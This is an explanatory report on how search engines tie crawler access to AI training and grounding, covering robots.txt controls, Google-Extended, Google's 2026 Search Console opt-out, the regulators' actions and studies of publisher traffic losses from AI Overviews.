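# Bundled consent: search access, AI training data and competition law

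## What does a website permit when it admits a search crawler?

Bundled consent means that a person or business cannot permit one use of data without permitting another. On the web it takes two forms. A website that wants to appear in search results may have to let the search company use its pages in AI products, and a user who opens an account on a platform such as a social network may have to let the company train AI models on their posts. Google is the most prominent example of the first form. For several years, a site that admitted Google's search crawler also let Google use its pages in some of its AI products, and could prevent this only by giving up some or all of its visibility in search.

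Regulators, courts and economists have raised two concerns about this. Publishers (here, anyone who makes content available on the web, from a newspaper to a recipe site) may get a poor bargain because they hand over material without payment or much choice. Rival AI developers may be harmed if they have to pay for pages, or do without them, while the search company gets the same pages for free. A practice can do either kind of harm without the other, but both concerns depend on some fairly ordinary engineering.

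### From article to search result

When a newspaper posts an article online, nobody can find it through a search engine until a crawler has visited it. A crawler is a program that automatically discovers and copies web pages; Google Search uses one called Googlebot. Googlebot finds new pages through links on pages it has already copied and through sitemaps, which are lists of addresses that site owners supply. Google runs its crawlers on thousands of machines at once. It distinguishes them from "fetchers", which typically make a single request on behalf of a user.

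Next, the search company analyses the copy and files it in an index, a database that connects words and subjects to the pages that contain them. The search engine answers queries from this index rather than going back to the web each time. When someone types "flood barrier cost", the engine looks up candidate pages and ranks them. Ranking has relied on machine learning for years. According to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, the company trains a ranking model on examples of ideal results, using signals such as users' behaviour on the Bing site and labels from human judges. Finally, the engine displays its results. The newspaper's result is a headline that links to the article and a snippet, which is a line or two of text.

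Publishers who ask for "search without AI" want to be listed in search results without supplying text to generative models, the kind that write answers. The phrase cannot mean search without any model, because ranking already uses machine learning.

### What AI developers do with the copy

A company that holds a copy of the article can use it to train a generative model. Training uses data to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For a language model, the software takes a stretch of text, computes the model's prediction for each next word or word fragment, compares the prediction with what the journalist wrote, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process across the flood article and an enormous number of other texts.

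Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a narrower task. A developer might train a general model on news articles paired with good short summaries, so that it writes answers suited to a search page. The same article can therefore be used at more than one stage of training, and a publisher who has refused "training" needs to know which models and stages the refusal covers.

Grounding does not change a model's parameters. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining grounding*, defines it as connecting a model's output to retrieved source material, so that the answer is based on documents the system can cite. Suppose that at noon a reader asks a chatbot whether the flood barrier will be ready by winter. The developer finished training the model months ago, so its parameters contain nothing about an article from that morning. The system runs a search, retrieves passages from the newspaper and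 other sites, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and its more conversational AI Mode both work this way.

Accounts differ on where the passages used in AI answers come from. In *Google's AI advantage*, Palmieri and Hufnagel describe AI Overviews and AI Mode as fetching live information in response to users' queries. Both work for Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers. Google's own definition, which covers its Gemini app and its cloud service for developers, refers to content from the Search index, according to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026). On Google's account, Google need not visit a newspaper's site when a user asks a question, and the answer is only as fresh as Googlebot's last copy.

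Either way, the company has to keep returning to the site. If the newspaper corrects the cost of the barrier at three o'clock, the morning's copy will produce wrong answers until a crawler or fetcher replaces it. Grounding therefore depends on the site's continuing permission, which the site can withdraw fairly quickly. Google generally refreshes its record of a site's crawling rules within 24 hours, and OpenAI gives a similar figure for its search results.

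Taking the article back out of a trained model is much harder. Its effect is spread across billions of parameters as tiny changes, mixed with those from the rest of the training data, so there is no separate entry to delete. A developer could train a new model without the article, but would have to repeat the full training process. Researchers are working on methods that avoid full retraining, called machine unlearning, but these only approximate the result, and it is hard to verify that they have worked. According to Rijo, Google has told the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), that it has no workable way to remove pages its search models have already learned from, and the CMA did not demand this in its decision of June 2026. Google had an obvious interest in giving that answer, though its claim is consistent with how training works.

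In practice, a refusal of AI training applies to future material. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a block on its training crawler as a signal to exclude the site's "future materials" from its training datasets. A newspaper that refuses after ten years of publishing therefore protects its new articles but perhaps little of its archive.

### Blocking a crawler and setting a token

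Site owners express these choices mainly in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification of it in September 2022. A newspaper that wanted to stay in Google Search while refusing some AI uses might write:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
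Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site, but an owner can also name a single directory, and so offer the archive while withholding current reporting. An owner who writes nothing has in effect agreed. When Microsoft introduced its first AI controls, its *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* stated that owners did not need to do anything to remain in its chatbot's answers, and that pages without the relevant tags might also be used for training. Whether a company needs a copyright licence on top of this tacit permission is a separate legal question.

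The robots.txt entries for GPTBot and Google-Extended look alike but do different things. GPTBot is a crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training material. If the newspaper blocks it and OpenAI respects the rule, GPTBot stops copying the newspaper's pages, which the newspaper can confirm in its server logs. Google-Extended is a control token, a name in robots.txt that governs how a company may use pages it has already copied. No crawler has that name, so if the newspaper blocks Google-Extended, Googlebot still copies its pages, but Google promises not to use those copies to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini app and Google's cloud service. The token does not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, for which Google offers other settings.

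A block and a token differ in what the site can check and enforce. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but Palmieri and Hufnagel point out that an owner who distrusts a crawler can block it with a firewall. A firewall cannot enforce a token, because the token governs use that happens later, inside the company that runs the crawler. A document from the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's standards and related reports, calls this the "crawl time vs. inference time" problem, because owners state their preferences when the crawler visits, but the use may come long afterwards, in another part of the business.

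One advantage of tokens is that a single visit can serve several purposes, which reduces the load on the site's servers. Google gives this as its reason for reusing crawled data. *AIPREF update*, a note on the IETF's work on AI preferences, similarly argues that a company can acquire content once, and each application can then use only the content whose owners have allowed that use. How well this works depends on the company's internal discipline, which outsiders have little means of judging.

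When a ChatGPT user asks about a page, OpenAI may send a fetcher called ChatGPT-User to read it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a person initiated the request. Anthropic lets sites block its equivalent, Claude-User, through robots.txt.

### What each company lets a site choose

The table sets out the main crawlers and settings as of early December 2026.

| Company | Crawler for search | To refuse training | To refuse use in AI answers | Search without AI? |
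|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Googlebot | Google-Extended (token), for Gemini models | Search Console setting for AI Overviews and AI Mode; Google-Extended for the Gemini app | Largely, through settings |
| Microsoft | Bingbot | NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE page tags; new preference from February 2027 | The same tags; new preference from February 2027 | Yes, through settings |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | GPTBot (crawler) | OAI-SearchBot (crawler) | Without training, yes; the search product is itself AI |
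| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | ClaudeBot (crawler) | Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User | Without training, yes; the search product is itself AI |
| Apple | Applebot | Applebot-Extended (token) | nosnippet page tag | Yes, through settings |
| Meta | None for a public web search engine | Meta-ExternalAgent (crawler) | Not comparable | No search listing at stake |

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate crawlers for search and for AI training, so the newspaper can admit OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot. This gives it a place in ChatGPT's search answers, which a model writes. Neither company offers a conventional list of links with no generative model involved.

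Google, Microsoft and Apple each send one main crawler for search and let site owners limit how the pages it copies are used. Google's setting for AI Overviews and AI Mode is in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, the setting affects neither conventional rankings nor training, so an owner who wants to avoid both AI answers and training must opt out in two places. Apple uses the pages Applebot copies for search in Spotlight, Siri and Safari, and may also train its models on them unless the site disallows Applebot-Extended. A third control, the nosnippet tag, governs whether Apple's models may use a page as context when they write an answer. PPC Land says these controls do not override one another.

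Microsoft is changing the controls it gives website owners over AI use of their pages. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists a training setting, a grounding setting and a "limited grounding" option, which admits a page to Microsoft's own AI products but not to the grounding services it provides to third parties. A publisher can thus bar training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. Microsoft will start honouring the new preferences on 1 February 2027, and sites that rely on the old tags have until 1 March to switch if they want to keep their restrictions. The owner's choices do not affect conventional Bing rankings.

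An owner who wants to refuse training everywhere has so far had to list every company's crawler or token by name and add new ones as they appear. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared token, `__usage_ai-training`, which is used in place of a crawler's name. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, wrote the draft specification. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google aims to support it in early 2027 and OpenAI in "the coming months". According to its help page, Anthropic has begun recognising the signal and is extending it across its services. The IETF's broader vocabulary for AI preferences, set out by Keller and Thomson (2026) in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, is still a working draft.

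The shared token concerns only training, but Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* that Google plans to treat it as a block on Google-Extended, which also controls grounding in the Gemini app. The plan therefore bundles two refusals, since a site that uses the shared token to refuse training will also drop out of Gemini's grounded answers unless its owner adds a separate rule for Google-Extended.

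### The old exchange, and Google's share of it

Search engines copied the web for decades before generative AI, and most site owners were glad of it because the search engines sent them visitors, whom they could turn into advertising income or subscriptions. Hardly any of them signed a contract. Search snippets held enough text to show what a page was about but usually too little to replace it, so readers still had a reason to visit. An AI-written answer uses the same copy but can leave the reader with less reason to click. Microsoft's engineers, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026), say that search indexing "was built to help humans decide what to read", whereas grounding, which supplies information for AI answers, "commits to an answer".

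A site loses more by refusing a search crawler when more people use that search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search, meaning search across the whole web. He found that nearly 90% of US queries went through Google by 2020, and almost 95% on mobile devices. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status", a designation for firms with substantial and entrenched market power. Palmieri and Hufnagel put Google's share of UK search, which supported the decision, at 90%.

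Bingbot also collects pages for both search and AI, yet few publishers complain about it. Palmieri and Hufnagel attribute this to Bing's small share of search. A newspaper can deny Microsoft its content by blocking Bingbot and lose only a few readers. By contrast, the CMA concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their content for search. This dependence makes it hard for them to refuse when Google couples search with AI.

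## How did Google join search access to AI use, and what has it separated?

When Google began putting AI-written answers into its search engine, it treated them as part of Search and did not ask publishers for a new permission. Googlebot was already visiting their sites. Google has since given site owners ways to refuse particular AI uses, but it added them one at a time over three years, and the earliest did not keep pages out of AI answers in Search.

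### A token for the chatbot, 2023

In May 2023 Google introduced the Search Generative Experience (SGE), a trial version of what became AI Overviews. It also had a chatbot, Bard (later renamed Gemini), and sold access to its models through Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. That July Google opened a public discussion about publishers' choices. Its vice president for trust, Danielle Romain (2023), conceded in *A principled approach to evolving choice and control for web content* that existing controls predated the new uses of AI.

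In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, so that sites could block it. Google followed on 28 September by announcing Google-Extended in *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023). This control token let sites decide whether their pages would "help improve" Bard and Vertex AI, including the future models behind them.

Romain's announcement did not mention Search. The token covered some Google products and not others, though a newspaper editor who read the announcement quickly might have thought it refused all of Google's AI. The editor could use the token to keep an article out of the training data for the next Bard model, but the same article, copied by the same crawler, remained available for the AI summaries that Google was testing in Search.

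### AI Overviews and the snippet tags, 2024

When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, it offered site owners no separate way to opt out. They had to rely on tools Google had designed for ordinary search results. The `nosnippet` tag blocks excerpts from a page, `data-nosnippet` excludes a marked passage from excerpts, and `max-snippet` limits an excerpt's length. The `noindex` tag removes the page from Search.

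These tags limit what AI Overviews can use, but they also affect conventional results. If the newspaper puts `nosnippet` on its flood-barrier article, the article keeps its place in the listing but loses the line of text describing it. With the partial tags, any passage the owner withholds from the AI answer also disappears from the snippet.

The *Financial Times* argued in an October 2024 letter to a House of Lords committee that Google-Extended covered only training, and that publishers had to leave Search to stop Google from using their articles to ground AI answers. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024) called this inaccurate, saying that Google-Extended also kept pages out of grounding in Gemini and Vertex AI, and that publishers could limit AI Overviews with snippet controls.

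Google was right about the token, and the newspaper had overstated its case by leaving out the snippet controls. But in its letter Google did not mention the main point of the complaint, that using those controls on AI Overviews also meant giving up ordinary snippets. Google also did not say whether its search division trained its own models on pages that had opted out.

### The options Google considered

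After ruling that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, Judge Mehta held a second trial in spring 2025 to decide on remedies. The exhibits included an internal Google slide about how much control publishers should have over the use of their content in Search. The slide uses the name SGE, which suggests that Google's staff wrote it before or around the launch of AI Overviews.

The table paraphrases the slide's six options from the transcription in Search Engine World's *Googles 5 Options and How it Decided to Force Websites into AI*. That transcription matches the descriptions in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025).

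| Option | What a publisher could do | Google's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No new controls | Limit display with existing tools, or leave the index | Likely unstable |
| 2. No new controls, but a new public account of `nosnippet` | Use `nosnippet` to limit grounding as well as display | Likely unstable |
| 3. Controls for parts of a page | Keep sections out of indexing, training and display | For discussion |
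| 4. Controls over display across the results page | Leave answer-style features and keep snippets and ranking | For discussion |
| 5. Separate SGE display from ordinary display | Leave SGE, while Google still trains on the content | For discussion |
| 6. Separate grounding from training in SGE | Refuse the use of content for grounding | Hard red line |

In the transcription of the slide, the "hard red line" label applies only to option 6, and Google's staff had left three other new controls open for discussion. Nate Hake, who posted the slide on the social network X, wrote more broadly that Google had drawn a "hard red line" against giving publishers choice. Option 6 was, however, the one that would have let a publisher stop Google from feeding its pages to the model that wrote the answers. Option 5 would only have kept content from appearing inside SGE.

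The slide gives no reason for the red line. Search Engine World, in an article openly hostile to Google, attributes it to money and quotes Google's product leads as writing that grounding would become "a space for monetization". That motive is plausible, and Google also had a simpler reason to resist, since each site that withdraws from grounding leaves the model with fewer pages to draw on.

The slide does not record a decision either. Search Engine Roundtable wrote that Google had settled on option 2, "unless I am mistaken", and Google's later conduct fits that guess. According to the slide, Google was then presenting `nosnippet` as a control over display only. By November 2024 it was telling the Lords committee that snippet controls applied to AI Overviews, and its guidance on AI features later listed them as the way to limit what Search shows from a page. Google had given publishers a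 fuller explanation of an existing control, under an option that its own staff had thought unlikely to last.

### What the search division could train on

Eli Collins, a vice president at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, testified at the same trial. According to Search Engine World, he confirmed that search teams could train the Gemini-based models behind AI Overviews on any page the crawler had copied, even where DeepMind respected an opt-out.

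Suppose a newspaper has disallowed Google-Extended. DeepMind removes the newspaper's articles from its data before training a Gemini model. The search division then adapts that model for writing search answers. This later training can use the pages Googlebot collected for Search, which still include the newspaper's articles. The version of Gemini in AI Overviews may therefore have been trained on articles that were excluded from the general model's training.

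Collins described what the search division was able to do. His answer does not establish how many opted-out pages it used, or whether they included any particular publisher's work. But Google's guidance supports the general point. Google tells site owners that its generative models in Search use publicly accessible, crawlable content "to learn patterns", as well as to ground their answers.

According to press accounts of the hearing, a document shown in court indicated that Google had removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens when it filtered out material from publishers that had opted out. Tokens here are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, not control tokens such as Google-Extended. Commentators have often repeated the figure, but it is weaker evidence than the slide of publisher options, because it does not appear there and rests on reports of the hearing.

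If the figure is right, opt-outs removed a large share of at least one dataset. Together with Collins's answer, it would also suggest that the search division had access to a good deal of text that DeepMind did not use. The figure compares the amount of text before and after filtering, so it does not mean that half of all publishers had opted out. A few very large sites could account for much of the volume. The figure also cannot cover everything Gemini learned from, since leading models of the period trained on trillions of tokens.

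### Google's defence

Google can fairly say that it never promised Google-Extended would do more. From the beginning, it described Google-Extended as a control for Bard and Vertex AI, and its documentation directed site owners to other tools if they wanted to limit Search. In April 2025, during the remedies trial, Google rewrote its description of Google-Extended. Its *Changelog* cites publishers' feedback as the reason. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reproduces the old wording, which referred to helping to "improve" Gemini and Vertex AI. According to Rijo, the new text explicitly mentioned training and defined grounding.

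Accurate documentation is only a partial answer, however. The old wording gave publishers no warning that another division could train on the pages they had withheld. Someone who knew that AI Overviews also ran on Gemini could reasonably have expected that refusing Gemini training would cover AI Overviews too.

Google argues more broadly that Search is one product and that AI is part of how it works. It describes its generative features as "rooted in" its core ranking and quality systems. These features find pages with the same ranking systems as ordinary results, and often run several related searches at once for one question. On this view, an AI Overview is the latest in a series of changes to the results page, much like the featured snippets that Google had long placed at the top.

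This is partly right, since nobody expects publishers to be able to opt out of spelling correction. But a common index does not oblige Google to use every page in it for every purpose. Google already let site owners keep text out of snippets while leaving their pages in the index, and in 2026 it built a similar control for AI answers.

### The Search Console setting, 2026

Google changed course in stages as the CMA moved towards ordering it to. On 28 January 2026, the day the CMA opened its consultation, Google said it was exploring a specific opt-out from AI features in Search. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* added that new controls must not break Search in a way that leaves users with a "fragmented or confusing experience".

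In February a senior Google executive told a London conference that building the controls was a "huge engineering project", according to PPC Land (2026). The difficulty was blocking a page from AI Overviews and AI Mode while keeping it indexed and ranked as usual. In March Google confirmed to the CMA that it was developing the controls.

Google began testing a new setting with some UK site owners on 3 June, the day the CMA imposed its order. The setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that a site's choice would not affect its ranking elsewhere in Search.

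Google began acting on site owners' choices on 17 June, and in July the setting appeared on some American accounts. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* collected reports from several owners. The marketing agency Something Inc. dates the end of the worldwide rollout to 31 August in *Google's generative AI search control*. The agency is the only source for that date, but the date is consistent with Google's current guide for site owners, which says a site must be included in the Search Console setting to appear in AI features.

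Google's help page *Search generative AI control* describes a setting in Search Console, where owners manage their sites as "properties". A property can be a whole domain, a subdomain or everything under one address, such as a newspaper's recipe section. For each property, the owner can include the content in AI features, exclude it, or inherit the choice made for the larger property above it. Google includes every site whose owner does nothing.

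When an owner excludes a property, Google stops linking to its pages in the AI features and stops using them to generate answers. The change generally takes a few days. Sections inherit the domain's setting, but a newspaper that excludes its whole domain can readmit its recipes section as a separate property. PPC Land describes the setting as domain-level, but Google's help page gives examples of sections within a site that can have their own setting. The UK order requires Google to provide controls for individual pages by 3 March 2027.

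The setting lets a site refuse grounding in AI search answers, which is in effect what Google's slide had called a hard red line. It also goes further than option 6, because it removes the site's links from the AI features as well.

### Which control governs which use

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The "Gemini" rows refer to the Gemini app and Vertex AI, and "search models" means the models that write AI answers in Google Search.

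| Use of a page | Blocking Googlebot | `nosnippet` | Disallowing Google-Extended | Excluding the site in Search Console |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing in search results | Lost, except perhaps a bare link | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Ordinary text snippet | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Out | Text withheld | No effect | Out |
| Fine-tuning of search models | No new copies from Googlebot | No stated effect | Limited, but extent unclear | No effect |
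| Training of Gemini models | No new copies from Googlebot | No stated effect | Refused | No effect |
| Grounding in Gemini | Out, as the text leaves the index | No stated effect | Refused | No effect |

Blocking Googlebot is the closest a site owner can come to refusing completely, but it does not affect copies Google already holds or block Google's other crawlers. It also does not reliably remove a site from Search. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains that robots.txt manages crawling and does not remove content. Google can still list an address it has found through links on other sites, without any text from the page. An owner who wants a page removed from Search has to let Googlebot crawl it and read a `noindex` tag.

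The status of fine-tuning is the least certain. According to The Keyword, Google's June announcement of the Search Console setting did not address the opt-outs from training and fine-tuning that the CMA had also ordered. Publishers had pressed for the fine-tuning opt-out in particular because they feared that, without it, Google could still reach their content indirectly after they refused grounding.

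On the setting's help page, Google now tells owners who want to "limit training" of the models behind AI search answers to use Google-Extended. On a generous reading, the token now binds the search division, and the gap that Collins described has closed.

The wording also allows a narrower reading. If DeepMind leaves a page out of the general Gemini model and the search division starts from that model, the token has already limited the search model's training, even if the search division later trains on the page itself. According to Rijo, the crawler documentation in September 2026 still named only the Gemini app and Vertex AI in its definition of the token. On 24 November, Google published a separate page about the token to better explain "what it covers". The main duties under the UK order took effect nine days later, including the duty to offer a way to refuse fine-tuning.

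### What is still joined

A site cannot appear in Google Search and also withhold its pages from all of Google's machine learning. Even after an owner excludes a site from AI features, Google may use its content to "power Google Search as a whole", for example to help its systems understand the language in queries and on web pages. Few publishers object to Google using their content to improve ranking. But the boundary between ranking and AI features matters more as the same kinds of model are increasingly used for both, and outsiders cannot see where Google draws it.

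Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, so a newspaper cannot use it to let the Gemini app cite its articles while keeping Gemini from training on them. The shared training signal due in 2027 does not clearly solve this problem. In the announcement that Schwartz quotes, John Mueller of Google describes no setting that would allow grounding alone. Microsoft's new preferences will separate training from grounding.

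A publisher's facts or products may still appear in Google's AI features after it opts out. Google warns that the features will continue to show material from other sites, which may resemble the excluded site's own. If another outlet has rewritten the newspaper's story about the flood barrier, an AI Overview can draw on the rewrite. The setting also does not change an owner's choices in other Google services, so a shop that has excluded its website may still appear in AI answers through the product listings it uploads to Merchant Center.

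For news publishers, the most awkward overlap involves Top Stories, the row of news articles that Google displays for topical searches. Google has long shown this row in conventional results, but it now sometimes places it inside an AI Overview. Search Engine Journal reports figures from NewzDash, a company that sells tracking of news visibility. When Top Stories appeared in the trending news results that NewzDash tracked, it was inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of American cases and 17.46% of British ones.

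John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, expects a site that opts out of AI features to lose its place in those rows. The site might have no other row to appear in, because NewzDash did not find the embedded row and the ordinary one on the same page. If Shehata is right, a newspaper that refuses AI answers will also lose some of the conventional search visibility that the new setting was supposed to protect.

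His conclusion is an inference that Google has not confirmed, and Google's help page does not explain what happens when a conventional feature appears inside an AI one. NewzDash has not published its sample sizes or the dates of its data, though Kyle Sutton, who heads search optimisation at *The Washington Post*, reported seeing the same placement more often. NewzDash plans to test what happens to Top Stories when a site opts out.

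## Can a publisher afford to refuse?

Since the summer of 2026, sites have been able to opt out of Google's AI answers and still appear in its search results. Whether publishers can afford to do so depends on how many readers they lose by opting out compared with how many they lose by staying in.

### What refusing has cost

Before the Search Console setting existed, a publisher that wanted to keep its text out of AI Overviews and stay listed in search had to give up its snippets. In 2019 Google ran an experiment that displayed news results in a similarly bare form, and traffic to the publishers fell by 45%. Liu (2026) notes in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that the CMA cited this figure in its January 2026 consultation.

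The German publisher Axel Springer reported a similar loss in 2014, during a dispute over payment for snippets. After Google showed some of the publisher's sites without snippets for two weeks, Axel Springer said visits from Google's search results had fallen by about 40%, and it gave in. The company had a reason to stress its dependence on Google, but Google's own experiment points to a loss of the same size.

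Hardly any site has given up its Google snippets. Liu, of Washington University in St. Louis, checked 3.3 million Google results and found that 0.2% had no snippet. Some of those were pages that Googlebot could not crawl.

Publishers may lose visits when they block AI crawlers from companies other than Google, even though doing so leaves their Google listing unchanged. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) followed 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers at some point before May 2024. It compared visits to each blocker with visits to newspapers that had not blocked, or had not yet done so. In the six weeks after a block, visits were about 7% lower than the comparison predicted.

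Three sources of traffic data, including a panel that records only human browsing, gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero. The effect became statistically uncertain after about 20 weeks and did not appear among news sites ranked below the top 100.

Their explanation is that chatbots mention a blocked newspaper less often, so fewer people think to visit it. The timing makes this hard to accept for training crawlers, because a model already trained on the newspaper would not lose that information within six weeks, and few people used chatbots to search the live web in 2023. Liu cites later work by Yu-Kai Lin, who found that news sites lost traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. On that evidence, a publisher may be able to refuse training without losing readers, as long as it still allows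 search.

### What staying costs

The best-known estimate of how AI Overviews affect clicks comes from the Pew Research Center. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 these people made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, and on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits.

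The comparison may be skewed because Google tends to show overviews for longer searches and for questions, and someone who asks a question may want only a short answer. The researchers fitted a statistical model that controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, and the odds of a click were still nearly 50% lower when an overview appeared. The model could not fully account for what people wanted from their searches. The team also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches, so some panellists may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

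An experiment avoids most of these problems. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people to install a Chrome extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and left them in place for the others. Over two weeks, the appearance of an overview cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not change. A second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%, according to Liu.

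People who volunteer to install an extension may not search like everyone else, and two weeks is a short time. But two randomized experiments agree closely, and their estimate is not far from Pew's. The best available figure is a loss of about 40% on searches that show an overview.

The effect on a publisher's total traffic is smaller, because many searches show no overview. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found overviews on 43% of American searches in July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If those searches would otherwise have produced clicks at the same rate as other searches, overviews would have removed about 17% of the clicks Google sends to outside sites. The share is probably lower, since Pew found that questions led to fewer clicks even when no overview appeared.

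Figures from the search-marketing trade vary more. Ahrefs, which sells tools to site owners, compared click rates for 300,000 search terms and found that the rate for top-ranked pages was 34.5% lower when an overview appeared. Search Engine Journal reports that Ahrefs later put the gap at 58%. The agency Seer Interactive found that click rates on searches with overviews fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December 2025, then partly recovered to 2.4% in February 2026.

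Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) pointed out that Seer had given two click-through rates for July 2025, 0.57% in an earlier chart and 1.8% in the new one. Seer Interactive (2026) also found that rates on searches without an overview rose from 2.8% to 3.8% over the same 13 months. Some of the recovery may therefore be unrelated to changes to AI Overviews.

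Publishers' own figures tend to show the largest declines. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the CMA that click-through rates had fallen by 89% in the worst case (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. Google also changed its ranking systems in that period, so AI answers may not account for all of the loss.

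### Google's answer

Google disputes that its traffic to websites has collapsed. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025), it said that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" year over year and that it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits in which the reader does not quickly return to Google. It also accused outside analysts of using flawed methods and isolated examples. Google did not publish the data behind these statements.

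Its claim about total clicks could be true and still be weak evidence about the present. If overviews appeared on 15% of searches in mid-2025 and reduced clicks on those searches by 40%, the overall loss was about 6%, which a modest rise in the number of searches could have offset. By Similarweb's figures, overviews became almost three times as common over the following year.

There is less support for the claim about quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw overviews and those who did not in how long they stayed on the pages they clicked through to, or in how often they left immediately. People who saw overviews also did not search more often or rate their searches as better.

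On 1 December 2026 Google added that its AI features send "billions of clicks" to websites each week, and that half of the sites that appear in the features daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, admitted to chuckling at such statements. Even if the click-through claim is accurate, the other half of those sites do no better. The claim also rests on clicks on links in AI answers, which cannot count the readers who would have clicked on an ordinary result if there had been no AI answer.

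Google has a stronger argument about the baseline, because its search page already gave many answers before AI Overviews. These included featured snippets, the boxed extracts that Google places above its results. Singh and Scott Morton, in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, argue that Google's conduct is unlawful, but they cite a dissenting estimate by Ethan Smith of the marketing firm Graphite. Smith agrees that overviews cut clicks by about 35% where they appear, but says that in 80% of those cases Google had previously shown a featured snippet, which also reduced clicks.

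If he is right, publishers lost part of this traffic years ago. An experiment that removes the overview without putting a snippet in its place compares today's page with one that has no answer at the top, which many readers had not seen for some time. It measures the traffic publishers lose to such an answer, which may be more than they lost when the overview arrived.

Some sites gain. Liu cites research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that AI Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities they could cite.

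### Which companies publishers block

If publishers fear Google more than its rivals, they might block Google's AI less often. At the end of 2023, Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that 79% of the most widely used American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, while 36% blocked Google-Extended. The sample in each country was small.

Counts from 2026 are less directly comparable, but they vary widely with the type of site counted. Zhao and Berman report that about 75% of the 30 newspapers they studied blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, usually before blocking Anthropic's or Perplexity's. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with fewer than 10% of the largest retailers.

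Liu's count covers about 202,000 sites of every kind that ranked in Google's top ten for a large sample of searches. By August 2026, 7% of them blocked Google-Extended, 4% blocked only other AI crawlers, and 89% blocked none. Among the roughly 90,000 publishers and news sites, 8% blocked Google-Extended and 4% blocked only other AI crawlers.

Sites that block Google-Extended may block other AI crawlers too, so these shares do not show which crawler sites refuse most often. Nearly two-thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended do so through a ready-made list that Cloudflare adds to a customer's robots.txt with one click. Among publishers and news sites that blocked AI crawlers without using that list, 3,014 blocked Google-Extended, while 3,719, more than half, blocked some other AI crawler but not Google-Extended.

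Fear of losing search traffic could explain this only if publishers disbelieved Google's statement that the token has no effect on ranking. Other explanations are at least as likely. Google-Extended appeared seven weeks after GPTBot, so publishers had less time to adopt it by the end of 2023. It also did little for publishers who were mainly worried about AI Overviews. Liu found that overviews cited sites that blocked the token on 40% of the results pages where those sites ranked in the top ten, compared with 47% for sites that blocked nothing.

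Publishers may also treat the two companies differently because Google is more likely to send them visitors. Liu cites an estimate by Shi and colleagues that 31.1% of Google searches send a visitor to another site, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. A publisher that blocks OpenAI but admits Google may be acting sensibly to keep traffic rather than giving in to pressure. The gap in blocking rates could result from either motive.

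### Why each might stay when all would rather leave

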